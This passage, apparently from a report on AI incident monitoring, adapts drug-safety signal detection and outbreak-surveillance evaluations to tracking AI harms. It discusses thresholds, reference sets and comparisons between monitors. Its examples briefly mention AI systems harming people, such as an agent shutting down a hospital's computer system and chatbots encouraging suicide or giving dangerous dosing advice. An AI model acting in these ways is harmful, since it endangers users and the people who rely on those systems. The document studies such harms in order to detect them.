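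Pooling makes a problem harder to detect if it affects only one language, as could happen if an update breaks only the Portuguese version of a product. When incidents in that language rise tenfold, from 0.5 to 5 a week, the chance of an alarm is 74% if the language is analysed separately but only 25% if it is pooled with the others. A monitor should therefore run both analyses. The European Medicines Agency likewise found advantages in analysing regions or countries separately in large international databases, but cautions that small databases may not benefit.

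A compromise is to estimate each language's rate separately and then shrink it towards the average of all of them. A language with 3 incidents where 0.5 were expected has a ratio of 6. If α, which sets the strength of the shrinkage, is 0.5, shrinking towards a common ratio of 1 reduces the ratio to 3.5. If α is 5, the ratio falls to about 1.5 and may not cause an alert. Software can estimate α from how much the rates vary between languages.

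Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) warn in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* that this works well with many groups and modest variation within each, but can mislead with few groups and large variation. The usual shortcut estimates α and then treats the estimate as certain, which makes the resulting ranges too narrow. They recommend a full hierarchical model, which treats α as unknown and carries its uncertainty into the final result. Even thirty languages may be too few groups if 25 of them have almost no incidents, because the other five then supply most of the information about α.

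Pooling can't correct for differences in recall between languages, so each language also needs its own expected count.

### Harms that need no count

Some incidents deserve investigation the first time they happen, but shrinkage prevents a purely statistical system from flagging them that early. The lower limit of the IC cannot exceed zero with fewer than three incidents, however small the expected count.

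Drug regulators therefore keep a list of designated medical events, which are usually caused by medicines. The European Medicines Agency recommends that assessors see every report of these events, regardless of the statistical results. The list is deliberately short, and staff should revise it as they gain experience.

The agency selects events for this list partly by how likely a drug is to be the cause, so severity alone is not enough. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 9 in 100,000 die by suicide each year, roughly the world average. About 9,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A user's suicide is therefore weak evidence against the chatbot, but a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged the suicide is strong evidence. The European Medicines Agency also suggests highlighting reports of deaths, but warns that investigating all of them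 may produce many false signals.

An AI list could include a driverless car that fails to stop after hitting someone, an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computer system, and a chatbot transcript with instructions that led to a serious injury. Each report itself describes a specific action by the system. Abraham and colleagues also propose fixed safety rules for critical infrastructure and vulnerable groups, which would apply regardless of their model's results.

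One report is enough to trigger such a rule, so duplicates don't affect it, but false reports are a serious problem. A single fake screenshot could start an investigation, so the first step should be a quick check of the original source. The rule also can't catch harms that look ordinary one at a time and are visible only in counts, such as those from a slightly biased hiring tool.

### Updates, new names and surges of news

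All of these methods assume that the product being monitored stays the same, but an update can change a chatbot overnight. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 incidents, of which 4% involve harm H, the same share as for other systems. After an update, 12 of the next 50 incidents involve that harm. That is 24% of the new incidents, six times the normal share, but the harm's share of all 1,050 incidents rises only to 5%, which gives a PRR of about 1.2. The European Medicines Agency warns that measures based on cumulative counts react slowly, especially after many reports have accumulated. A monitor should therefore also calculate the ratios for recent months alone and for the period since each major update.

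A new name causes a different error, a missed alarm. Suppose a product normally has two incidents a week and the alarm threshold is seven. The company renames the product, and the following week has eight incidents, four under each name. The old name's count stays below the threshold, and the new name has no baseline. A permanent identifier for the product, with the name and version in separate fields, would keep all eight incidents in one series. Analysts could still separate the versions when enough incidents include the version.

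Changes to the monitor have the same effect. If its operators replace the language model that classifies reports, the counts may jump even though nothing has changed in the world. Analysts could run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks to measure the jump, then adjust the baseline.

A surge of AI news raises the counts in many series at once. Suppose 1,000 series each average five incidents a week, and a count of twelve or more triggers an alert. In a normal week, about five or six series give false alarms. If extra coverage doubles the number of recorded incidents without a change in actual harm, about 300 series give false alarms. False discovery control doesn't prevent this, because the counts are higher than the model expects.

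Using each harm's share of all recorded incidents corrects for a general surge in reporting, but not for a surge in reporting on one harm. It would also hide a real increase that affected every harm at once. When many series rise in the same week, staff should first check whether the extra entries describe new incidents or old ones that reporters have just discovered. They can usually tell faster from the incident dates than from another statistical adjustment.

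## Tests on known drug harms that show how thresholds perform

The cut-offs used in drug safety are mostly conventions, so researchers test them on old cases whose outcome they know. They draw up a reference set of drug-harm pairs, including some that regulators later confirmed and others in which the researchers believe the drug does not cause the harm. They then restore the database to how it looked in each earlier month and apply the cut-off. If the first alert comes in March 2010 for a harm that regulators confirmed in June 2012, the lead time is 27 months. An alert for a pair believed to be unrelated counts as a false alert.

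### Earlier warnings and their cost

In *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested an alert threshold on EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions. They listed the 532 reactions added to the official product information of 191 medicines between September 2003 and March 2007, and kept the 405 that were medically important. Their rule raised an alert when a drug-reaction pair had at least three reports and the lower confidence limit of its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) was above 1.

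| When the rule raised an alert | Important harms |
|---|---|
| Before the usual methods found the harm | 217 (54%) |
| After the usual methods found it | 79 (20%) |
| Not during the study | 109 (27%) |

For the 217 harms that the screening caught early, the alerts came first by an average of 2.45 years. The screening gained no time on the other 188, so the average gain across all 405 harms was about 1.3 years. Over the same period, the rule produced 1,561 alerts that needed assessment, or 7.2 for each harm it caught early.

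An early alert might not have led to an early discovery, since an assessor who read three sketchy reports in 2004 might well have closed the case. On the other hand, the list held only harms that regulators eventually accepted, so the rule got no credit for detecting real harms that everyone else missed. The rule gave a late alert or none for 188 harms, and the team could explain why for 111 of them. EMA concluded that screening should supplement the established methods, not replace them.

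### The cut-off matters more than the formula

The best evidence comes from PROTECT, a five-year European project in which regulators and drug companies tested 15 alert rules based on five different formulas. They used 220 products and seven databases, four of them belonging to companies, and recalculated the alerts monthly. No rule was best everywhere. The choice of cut-off made a large difference to the recall and precision that a database could achieve, but the choice of formula made no appreciable difference. EMA's summary of the results, *PROTECT* (2016), advises picking whichever formula is easiest to run and interpret.

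This is not very surprising, because the formulas all compare the same observed count with much the same expected count. For System X in the previous section, the PRR, the odds ratio and the information component gave the same result as each other, and only the stricter cut-off for EB05 gave a different one.

In later work on EudraVigilance, raising the minimum from three reports to five removed 25% of the false alerts but lost 12% of the early detections of true harms. If those percentages held for the 2010 figures, assessors would have had about 336 fewer false alerts and 26 fewer early warnings, or roughly 13 fewer false alerts for each warning lost. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for rashes but not for liver failure. Raising the threshold for the lower limit of the PRR was a worse way to reduce work because it lost many more true harms. The European Medicines Agency's guideline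 also reports that the lower limit works better alone than with an extra minimum for the ratio itself, which is evidence against the old convention of requiring a PRR of at least 2.

Designers of an AI incident monitor can use these lessons, but they can't assume their rules will have the same recall and precision. When one rule outperformed another in one of the PROTECT databases, it usually did so in the others too, but recall and precision varied between databases. The agency therefore recommends testing a rule on the database where it will be used, and testing it again as the contents change.

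Precision also fell as products got older, whatever the method. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a commentary on these methods, attributes the fall to broader use, publicity and more background reports. Another likely reason is that having many reports narrows the range of plausible values, so even a small bias can push the lower limit above 1. The agency suggests that the threshold could vary with a product's time on the market. For a chatbot, it might make sense to count that time from each major update.

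Richer data did not eliminate false alerts either. PROTECT researchers also screened British general practice records, which cover patients whether or not anyone suspects a drug of causing harm. They got around 500 alerts and closed more than 400 at the first check, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*.

### A test on harms that were still new

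Testing a method on well-known harms is a poor guide to how well it will find unknown ones. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, therefore built a reference set from the safety changes that the FDA made to drug labels in 2013. They started with 975 changes and applied ten filters, which removed harms that an earlier label had mentioned, harms too vague to search for, and harms already seen in trials before approval. This left 62 true drug-harm pairs. For controls, they reshuffled the same drugs and harms into 75 new pairs and checked that none of the harms appeared on the paired drug's label.

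They scored every pair with the FDA's gamma-Poisson shrinker, using only the reports received by a given date. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true harm scores higher than a randomly chosen control. It would be 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect method.

| Reports up to | AUC | Median score of true harms | Median score of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
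| End of 2007 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| End of 2010 | 0.75 | 1.66 | 0.55 |
| End of 2012 | 0.82 | 1.65 | 0.55 |
| September 2013 | 0.81 | 1.65 | 0.59 |

Even five years before the label changed, the reports held some information about which pairs were harmful. But the AUC measures only how well the scores rank the pairs, so a threshold can perform badly even when the ranking is good. Half of the true harms scored 1.65 or less in 2013, the year the FDA acted on them. EB05 is always lower than this score, so the common EB05 cut-off of 2 would have missed at least half of the harms that year.

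The AUC had already reached 0.82 before the first of the 2013 label changes, so reports prompted by the warnings can't explain much of the improvement. But hints may have circulated earlier, because the FDA's internal investigations can begin up to two years before a label changes, as Harpaz and colleagues note. The AUC of 0.75 from the end of 2010 is therefore a safer estimate of what screening could have achieved on its own.

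### Weak points of reference sets

A threshold tuned on well-known harms can be too high for new ones. Harpaz and colleagues also counted medical articles that linked each drug to each harm. Earlier researchers, working with well-known harms, had required three articles before raising an alert. For the new harms, that rule had an F1 score of 34 out of 100, while requiring just one article scored 65. Doctors may have published dozens of papers on a well-known reaction but only one on a new reaction. An AI monitor tuned on the best-known chatbot deaths, each with hundreds of articles, would probably have a threshold far too high for the next problem.

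The single-article rule also shows how a balanced test set inflates precision. The rule flagged 33 of the 62 true harms and 6 of the 75 controls, a precision of 85%. In a database where one pair in a hundred is a true harm, the same rates would give a precision of about 6%.

Some of the "harmless" pairs may be real harms that are missing from the label because nobody has noticed them yet. *Standard-based comprehensive detection of adverse drug reaction signals from nursing statements* screened hospital records, checked the results against a published list of side effects, and found support in FDA reports for some pairs that appeared to be new. Such errors make a method look worse than it is, but usually not by much. If 10% of the controls were really harms and scored like the known harms, a true AUC of 0.84 would be measured as 0.81.

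A bias in the other direction is harder to estimate. The FDA considers spontaneous reports, along with trials and other studies, when it decides whether to change a label. Harms absent from those reports were therefore less likely to get onto the list, so testing how well the reports reveal listed harms is partly circular. Harpaz and colleagues warn against using the same source to build a reference set and to test methods, but some overlap is hard to avoid with label changes.

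Partly for these reasons, the European Medicines Agency considers measured recall and precision useful mainly for comparing rules on the same database at the same time.

### vigiRank and the quality of reports

Disproportionality gives a vague complaint the same weight as a detailed case history. vigiRank, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed for VigiBase, also uses the number of reports that are nearly complete, the number from the last three years, the number with a written account, and the number of countries with more reports of the drug-event pair than expected. It adds weighted contributions from each and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

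*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example of a drug-event pair with eight reports. Three are nearly complete, three are recent, three have a written account, and four countries show an excess. With disproportionality included, the total is −1.45, and the score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.45), or 0.19. A pair with only disproportionality would score 0.023, and the highest possible score is 0.34.

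On VigiBase as it stood at the end of 2004, vigiRank had an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.736 for the information component and 0.707 for a plain count of reports. The gain was modest, and the plain count did surprisingly well. The centre began using vigiRank routinely in 2014, which allowed a test on harms whose outcome nobody yet knew. Both columns below cover new drugs and serious reactions with at most 30 reports, from at least two countries.

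| | vigiRank, 2014 | Disproportionality alone, 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that staff assessed | 194 | 1,592 |
| Sent to experts for in-depth assessment | 18 (9%) | 215 (14%) |
| Judged to be signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| Assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |

Staff needed fewer than half as many assessments per signal, which would matter a great deal to a small team. The evidence is thin, however, because with five signals instead of six the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The procedure also changed along with the formula. In 2014 staff worked down a ranked list from the top, whereas in the earlier years they assessed every pair that newly crossed the threshold. The 194 pairs with the highest information components might also have yielded more than 1.2%, and Caster and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gain. A "signal" here is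 a decision by experts to circulate a warning, which doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm.

The idea should still suit AI incidents, because reports of them vary in quality. A post with a full transcript, a date and a model version deserves more weight than "this app is dangerous". Recency could mean the period since the last update. Geographic spread needs more care. One news agency story can appear in twenty countries, so a monitor should remove duplicates before counting countries. Requiring reports from two countries would also exclude a fault that affects only the Portuguese version of a product. The weights would have to come from AI data too. Caster and colleagues think refitting the model is the approach most likely to work in a new database, and refitting requires a reference set.

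### Social media performed badly

WEB-RADR, a European project on new sources of drug safety data, tested whether the same statistics would work on social media. The result is relevant to AI monitors that search social media posts, as the Loss of Control Observatory does on X. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (2018) covers public Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 that mentioned any of 75 drugs. There were 4.3 million posts for the drugs in the project's reference set of 200 validated signals, and 2 million for those in Harpaz's set. Software identified the drug and the symptom in each post. The researchers then applied the PRR, the information component and simple counting to the posts and to VigiBase reports from the same three years.

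| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the project's own set | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| AUC on Harpaz's set | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Most harms detected early, of the project's 200 | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Most harms detected early, of Harpaz's 62 | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

An AUC of about 0.5 means that using the posts to rank true harms worked no better than chance. The 31 early detections therefore don't show that the posts were useful, because flagging 16% of all pairs at random would also catch about 16% of the true ones. VigiBase did better but not well, probably in part because the test used only three years of its reports. The researchers advised against prioritizing broad screening of social media over other drug safety work.

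The poor result may reflect the software rather than social media itself. The software mostly matched text against lists of terms, and a match for "headache" can't easily distinguish a drug that causes headaches from one that cures them. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, calls the technique extremely basic even for its time and says that it severely weakens the conclusion. Alternatively, people may seldom post about rare, serious reactions, or may not connect them with a drug, in which case better software would find little more. Rerunning the test on the same posts with a current language model would distinguish between the two explanations.

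*Validation of new signal detection methods for web query log data* compared search engine queries with standard screening of FDA reports. The queries had a sensitivity of 80% but also gave many false positives. Because the reference standard was another algorithm's alerts rather than confirmed harms, the 80% measures agreement between two screening methods.

The WEB-RADR result is a strong warning against tracking AI incidents by counting posts that contain a product's name and an alarming word. It applies less to posts that document a single event, because a chatbot user can attach a screenshot of the answer, which is more direct evidence than a patient can post that a drug damaged their liver.

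### Testing language models on the past

Since the standard formulas are so alike, the commentary on disproportionality suggests that significant improvement may need different kinds of methods. Language models are an obvious candidate, because they can weigh the details of each report as an assessor would. But testing them on old harms is less reliable than testing the older formulas, because a model trained in 2026 has the FDA's 2013 warnings and years of news about them in its training data. If it rates a 2010 report on one of those drugs as suspicious, nobody can tell whether the rating came from the report or the later warning.

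Researchers could test only on harms that emerged after the language model's training data end, but this leaves few cases and very short lead times. They could also replace drug names with codes before the model sees the reports, although a distinctive reaction may still identify the drug. It is safer to have the model only extract facts from the reports, such as the product, the harm and the date, and to generate alerts with a formula that uses no information about later events. The most convincing test, suggested by vigiRank's trial, is to run the model on incoming reports and record its alerts before anyone knows the outcome.

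### A reference set for AI harms

For each confirmed harm, a reference set for AI would need the product and version, a code for the harm, the date of the first public report in each language, and the date of the first official action, such as a regulator's order or a court ruling. It should date the company's own fix separately, because the fix may come before any official action. Lead times of 2.45 years are possible only with products that stay on the market unchanged, whereas OpenAI began to reverse its April 2025 change to GPT-4o within days. A rule that needed a month of reports would have been useless there, even if it gave early warning of an official response.

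Proof that a harm was real should come from outside the monitor's own sources, for example from court findings, company logs or mandatory accident reports. Researchers can use news coverage to date the first report of a harm, but if they also use it to choose which harms to include in the test, a news-based monitor will score well because the test includes only harms that made the news.

Controls would be harder to choose than for drugs. Reshuffling products and harms would produce pairs such as a facial recognition camera and wrong dosing advice, which no rule would flag. Pairing the harm with another chatbot would be a harder test, but a risky one, since chatbots often share faults. Controls could instead come from the same product at other times. If an update in May caused a confirmed rise in dosing errors, the months before it could serve as controls, provided that nothing else changed.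 These controls would also show how often a rule raises false alarms during ordinary surges of AI news.

The set need not be huge, but with 62 harms, a recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and splitting the results by language would widen it. Harpaz and colleagues kept at most about one in fifteen of their initial candidates, so the search would have to start with many hundreds of incidents. They stress that such a set goes out of date quickly and needs a community to maintain it.

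Drug safety has two public datasets that could serve as models. Harpaz and colleagues released their set as a spreadsheet. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* describes a downloadable list, created by PROTECT, of the known reactions to centrally authorised EU medicines. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor could supply many candidate harms and the dates of early reports. But both collect incidents and hazards, so someone would still have to confirm the harms independently and choose the controls.

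Testing thresholds on past data also requires knowing what the monitor's database contained on each past date. Incident dates don't show this, because editors may have added an entry a year after the incident, and a new classifier may since have relabelled it. Operators could easily solve this by saving a dated copy of the whole database every month, including the items that the filter rejected.

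## Field comparisons of outbreak-detection systems

Replaying an old database shows when a formula could have raised an alert, but not whether people would have noticed one report among thousands. Epidemiologists have tested this too, by running several outbreak-detection systems over the same period and checking which ones reported real outbreaks before the authorities did.

### How the main systems work

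ProMED, the oldest of these systems, began in 1994. Its expert moderators gather reports from local media, observers in the affected region and official sources, and email them to anyone who signs up. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) followed in 1997. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Keller, Blench and colleagues, 2009) describes how GPHIN took news in nine languages from commercial databases. Software sorted and translated the articles, analysts reviewed them, and only subscribers could see the results. HealthMap, from Boston, is mostly automated and open to everyone. It maps reports from sources including Google News, WHO announcements and ProMED. The European Commission's MedISys is fully automated and covered 60 languages by 2010.

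The comparisons also include BioCaster and the University of Helsinki's Puls, which were fully automated, and Georgetown University's Argus, which relied heavily on analysts. *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance* (Hartley, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) reports that Argus's analysts spoke about 40 languages between them and searched local media for signs of social disruption, which can appear before anyone names a disease.

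In 2017, WHO and partners including the European Commission launched Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) to bring existing systems together. GPHIN is one of its feeds. *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022* describes an earlier version of EIOS that monitored around 15,000 sources, sorted items into more than 600 categories and recognised the places they mentioned. Users save a selection of sources, topics, countries and languages as a "board", which they read every day.

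EIOS 2.0 replaced the earlier version at the end of September 2025. The *EIOS Newsletter* of November 2025 lists artificial intelligence, new data sources and a better multilingual interface among the changes. By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using the system, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. The evaluations of EIOS described below all used data from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how well version 2.0 works.

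### From 666,000 items to four events

WHO now publishes weekly figures for its screening. The first column below comes from its *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026), and the second from the *Record*'s account of a later week that summer.

| Stage | 15–21 June 2026 | 29 June–5 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 666,000 | 672,000 |
| Kept for detailed assessment | 36 | 14 |
| Left after removing repeats | 33 | 13 |
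| Escalated for action | 23 | 8 |
| New events verified | 4 | 2 |

In the June week, WHO kept about one item in 18,500. The number of items scanned was almost the same in both weeks, but the number kept fell by more than half, so the volume of incoming text is a very poor measure of how much is going wrong.

WHO also published one rapid risk assessment in the June week, on yellow fever worldwide, but it may not have resulted from any of that week's four events. The stages in the table don't follow a single batch of items, since staff may verify a signal in a later week than the one it arrived in.

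*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how WHO gets from a news report to a risk assessment. An analyst who finds an article about unexplained deaths compares it with other reports and past trends, and consults disease specialists. The analyst can then discard the item, monitor it for up to two weeks, or treat it as a signal. To verify a signal, WHO can ask its own staff, who work in 147 countries and territories, or formally ask the national office that each government has designated for this purpose. Every verified event gets an initial risk assessment, and some get a fuller one, which took two to three days in the paper's example of a cholera outbreak.

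### Seven systems and one flu virus

The most detailed comparison, *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013), tested seven systems on H5N1 bird flu over a single month, March 2010. The reference standard was 29 officially reported events, of which 14 were human events from WHO and 15 were animal outbreaks from the World Organisation for Animal Health. An event counted as found only if the system picked it up before the official notice.

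The researchers measured recall twice. They first checked which events an analyst could have identified from the items that six of the systems produced during March. Later, they searched all seven systems by hand for each of the 29 events, with no date limit.

| System | Recall, March items | Precision, March items | Recall, later search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 31% | 9% | 72% |
| BioCaster | 38% | 12% | 52% |
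| GPHIN | not tested | not tested | 41% |
| HealthMap | 38% | 9% | 62% |
| MedISys | 38% | 3% | 55% |
| ProMED | 31% | 24% | 48% |
| Puls (University of Helsinki) | 38% | 14% | 38% |
| All combined | 72% | 3% | 93% |

Recall was usually higher in the later search, partly because the first test ignored anything a system had found before 1 March. Reports are also much easier to find when you already know what you are looking for, so the first column is closer to what a duty officer would experience.

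Barboza and colleagues counted repeats as errors, along with accurate reports that arrived on or after the day of the official notice, so a precision of 3% doesn't mean that 97% of the items were false. Still, someone using all six systems would have read 788 items to find 21 events early.

Combining the systems helped a lot, but less than their individual scores would suggest. Six of the 29 events appeared early in only one system, and two appeared early in none. If the systems had detected events independently, those numbers would have been about one and zero. Some outbreaks were evidently hard for all the systems to detect, perhaps because local media barely covered them, and an eighth system with similar sources would probably have missed them too.

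The combined systems detected events an average of 10.2 days before the official notice (margin of error 6.7 to 13.8 days). This average covers only the 27 events that at least one system caught early. Individual systems averaged between 2.2 and 7.8 days, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

Barboza and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by these results. With 29 events, a recall near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Rankings also change with the task. *International Epidemic Intelligence at the Institut de Veille Sanitaire, France* (Rotureau, Barboza and colleagues, 2007) found that GPHIN produced more signals than ProMED and produced them sooner, but using it meant reading 500 to 2,000 reports a day. In the later search, ProMED found slightly more events than GPHIN.

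### Human moderators and copied reports

A second study, *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2014), covered many diseases instead of one. Two epidemiologists took 86 events from the French public health institute's weekly bulletin for 2010 and searched six systems for earlier reports of each. They also recorded where each system had got its first report, which changed the results considerably.

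| System | Languages | Who selects reports | Found before the bulletin | Found first-hand before the bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 50 | People | 71% | 70% |
| GPHIN | 9 | People | 72% | 72% |
| ProMED | 7 | People | 72% | 71% |
| HealthMap | 7 | Mostly software | 85% | 50% |
| MedISys | 60 | Software | 78% | 51% |
| BioCaster | 7 | Software | 73% | 43% |

The last column excludes events that a system first picked up from one of the other five. HealthMap had the highest recall when those events were counted, but not when they were excluded. In the automated systems, 39% of early reports came from another system, compared with 1% in the moderated ones. After adjusting for language, region and type of disease, Barboza and colleagues found that systems with human moderation were 53% more likely to detect an event early without relying on another system.

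That is good evidence for employing people, but 53% is probably too high. The researchers recorded only the first report in each system. If MedISys picked up a ProMED post on Monday and a local newspaper article on Tuesday, the event counted as copied, even though MedISys would have found it on its own a day later. The comparison also covers only three systems of each kind, and they differed in much more than moderation.

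Supporting more languages didn't guarantee better results. GPHIN, which supported nine languages, found 72% of events first-hand, while MedISys, which supported 60, found 51%. Seven languages (English, Spanish, French, Russian, Portuguese, Arabic and Chinese) accounted for 97% of the reports. But only 53% of the original reports were in English, so an English-only system would have missed many of them or found them only once an English version appeared.

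Together, the six systems detected 84 of the 86 events before the bulletin came out. This 98% is less impressive than it sounds because the French institute relied on systems like these to find events for the bulletin, so an outbreak that all six missed was unlikely to be listed. The researchers started from known events, so they couldn't measure precision.

Copying may also explain why systems often seem equally fast. Barboza and colleagues cite a 2012 comparison of BioCaster, EpiSPIDER and HealthMap by Lyon, Nunn and colleagues that found no difference in timeliness. EpiSPIDER and HealthMap both used ProMED's reports, so for some outbreaks they may have been passing on the same post.

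### From the first case to the public report

A system can report an outbreak before the official notice and still be late, so Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010) measured time from the first patient's symptoms or hospital visit in 281 outbreaks that WHO verified between 1996 and 2009. The median delay was 23 days to discovery of the outbreak and 32 days to the first public report.

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, added five more years, for a total of 347 outbreaks.

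| Milestone | Median days from the start of the outbreak |
|---|---|
| Discovery | 20 |
| First public report | 32 |
| Laboratory confirmation | 36 |
| Report by WHO | 49 |

By these medians, a monitor that was ten days ahead of WHO in a typical outbreak on the list would still have been more than five weeks behind the first case. The medians don't measure the recall or precision of any one system, because the first public report could come from ProMED, GPHIN, HealthMap, WHO or a local official, and the list contains only outbreaks that WHO eventually announced.

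Delays varied greatly by region. The median time to a public report was 43 days in Africa and 19 in the Western Pacific.

Kluberg and colleagues estimate that over the 19 years, the speed of outbreak discovery improved by an average of 5.5% a year and the speed of public reporting by 2.5%. They also describe an 84% reduction in discovery delay after new International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007, but this misreads their own result. The figure means that an undiscovered outbreak became 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day, which would shorten the typical delay by a little under half. The regulations may not have caused this change, since the difference was larger when the researchers split the data at June 2005.

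### Recent tests of EIOS and language models

Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, has measured the effect of reading more sources. For two weeks in July 2023, its duty officer read a board of 56 chosen sources while an evaluator read one with more than 1,000. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compares both boards with the 20 signals the team reported in that time.

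| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to read | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured, of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

Signals appeared on the larger board a median of half a day earlier. At ten seconds per article, the extra reading would take about 96 hours, more than two weeks' work for one person, and would find one more signal. The remaining four signals came from restricted channels such as the EU's early warning system, so monitoring more news would not have found them. The 20 signals included only those the team had noticed, so true recall was probably lower for both boards.

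The evaluation also found that 21 of the 56 sources were inactive by December 2023, and EIOS had marked only five of those 21 as inactive. A feed that stops working looks the same as a source with nothing to report, and the team had no routine check to tell them apart.

South Korea's disease control agency measured lead time instead. Over five months in 2023, its staff reduced 99,945 items to 2,844 signals and 425 events. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* reports that eight of those events appeared in the agency's records an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. The agency had learned of another seven from WHO's site, and it had not classed five more WHO postings as events. Counting those seven as zero days' lead lowers the average to about 11 days.

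Even this doesn't show that the Koreans were faster than WHO at detection. WHO also uses EIOS and posts an event only after verifying and assessing it, so its staff may have seen the same article on the same day.

Counting reports gave much worse results than reading them. Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022), in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, tested whether the number of reports in HealthMap and EIOS rose in time to reveal 238 outbreaks of seasonal flu in 24 countries. The systems had information on 73.5% of the outbreaks, but gave a timely warning of only 9.2%. Seasonal flu is a hard case because journalists have little reason to report quickly on it, but the same is probably true of many familiar AI harms, such as deepfake scams.

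There is still little evidence on language models in live outbreak detection. WHO's African office has built a browser extension that highlights likely alerts in EIOS. The *EIOS Newsletter* of September 2025 says the extension improves speed and accuracy, but gives no figures. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Infectious Disease Surveillance* tested several models on tweets in which people said they had Covid-19. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, had the best precision, at 94%, while a much older kind of classifier had the best recall. The models are several generations old, and sorting tweets about a known disease is easier than detecting a new disease. A more useful test would measure whether a current model can pick out the 16 signals from the German team's 35,546 articles.

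### Official confirmation as a standard

Most of these studies treat official announcements as the truth. A monitor therefore looks fast when a health ministry is slow to announce an outbreak, and its correct report is counted as a false alarm if the ministry never tests for the outbreak or never announces it. Barboza and colleagues think few of the items they rejected in the H5N1 study were real outbreaks of this kind, because most were repeats or had nothing to do with confirmed cases. But nobody knows how many unannounced outbreaks the systems also missed.

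Official records are no longer independent of the monitors either. WHO quotes an official at the World Organisation for Animal Health who estimates that information from EIOS now leads to 10 to 15% of all official reports of exceptional animal health events. A study that repeated the H5N1 comparison today would partly be comparing EIOS with reports that EIOS had prompted.

A fast report also does little good unless someone uses it. The German team reported 223 signals between February and August 2023, and 27 of them (12%) reached the weekly call with the federal states. When Martín-Sánchez and colleagues asked the six officers whether signals from EIOS led to public health action, two agreed, two disagreed and two were neutral. The officers had different views of what counts as action, and some thought informing the right people was enough.

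Even a prompt response can come too late to contain an outbreak. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a study of the 2009 flu pandemic, estimates that faster testing of samples from California could have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. By then the virus had spread throughout Mexico and the United States, so the authors doubt that anyone could have contained it.

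### Running AI monitors side by side

The case for using several monitors also applies to AI, provided that they draw on different sources. A collection of user complaints or hospital reports would probably add more to the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database than a third news monitor would. Each entry should also record where the monitor first found the incident. Without that information, HealthMap would have looked like the best system in the French study, and an AI monitor that copies incidents from other monitors could look just as good.

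The evidence also supports paying people to select reports. The evidence for using local-language analysts is weaker, because none of these studies separated their language skills from their judgement. Argus, which had many native-language readers, did best in the H5N1 search but no better than GPHIN or ProMED in the French study. An AI incident monitor could test the value of language skills by giving the same week of Portuguese news to a Portuguese-speaking analyst and to an equally experienced colleague who reads only translations.

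Copying the German evaluation would take little work. It needed one extra reader for two weeks, and it produced figures for recall, precision and delay that no public AI monitor has for its whole process. However, the right balance between speed and workload may differ for AI incidents. Gaining half a day didn't justify 34,000 extra articles for a team watching for outbreaks abroad, but it could matter when a faulty update reaches every user of a chatbot overnight.

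AI monitors lack two things that made the outbreak studies possible: an office that has to answer questions and a laboratory test. WHO can send a formal request to a government, but a company may not reply when an AI monitor asks about a newspaper story. A laboratory can determine whether a sample from a sick chicken contains H5N1, and a laboratory in another country can repeat the test. Investigators can use a company's log to prove that a chatbot recommended double the safe dose, but no test can establish how far months of conversations contributed to a suicide. Rerunning those conversations may give different answers because the model has changed.

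A first comparison of AI monitors should therefore use incidents that somebody can confirm independently, such as self-driving collisions, data deletions recorded in surviving logs, and wrong advice preserved in a transcript. Researchers who don't work for any of the monitors could take about 100 of these, in several languages, from a reference set like the one proposed for testing thresholds, then search each monitor for its first entry on each incident. They would have to exclude incidents that became official only because a monitor had publicised them.

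## Case histories of early, late and false alarms

Dated histories of single cases show how long each step towards a warning took, and scanning the news often took little of that time. Averages over dozens of outbreaks don't explain why one warning reached people in time and another didn't.

### SARS, 2002–2003

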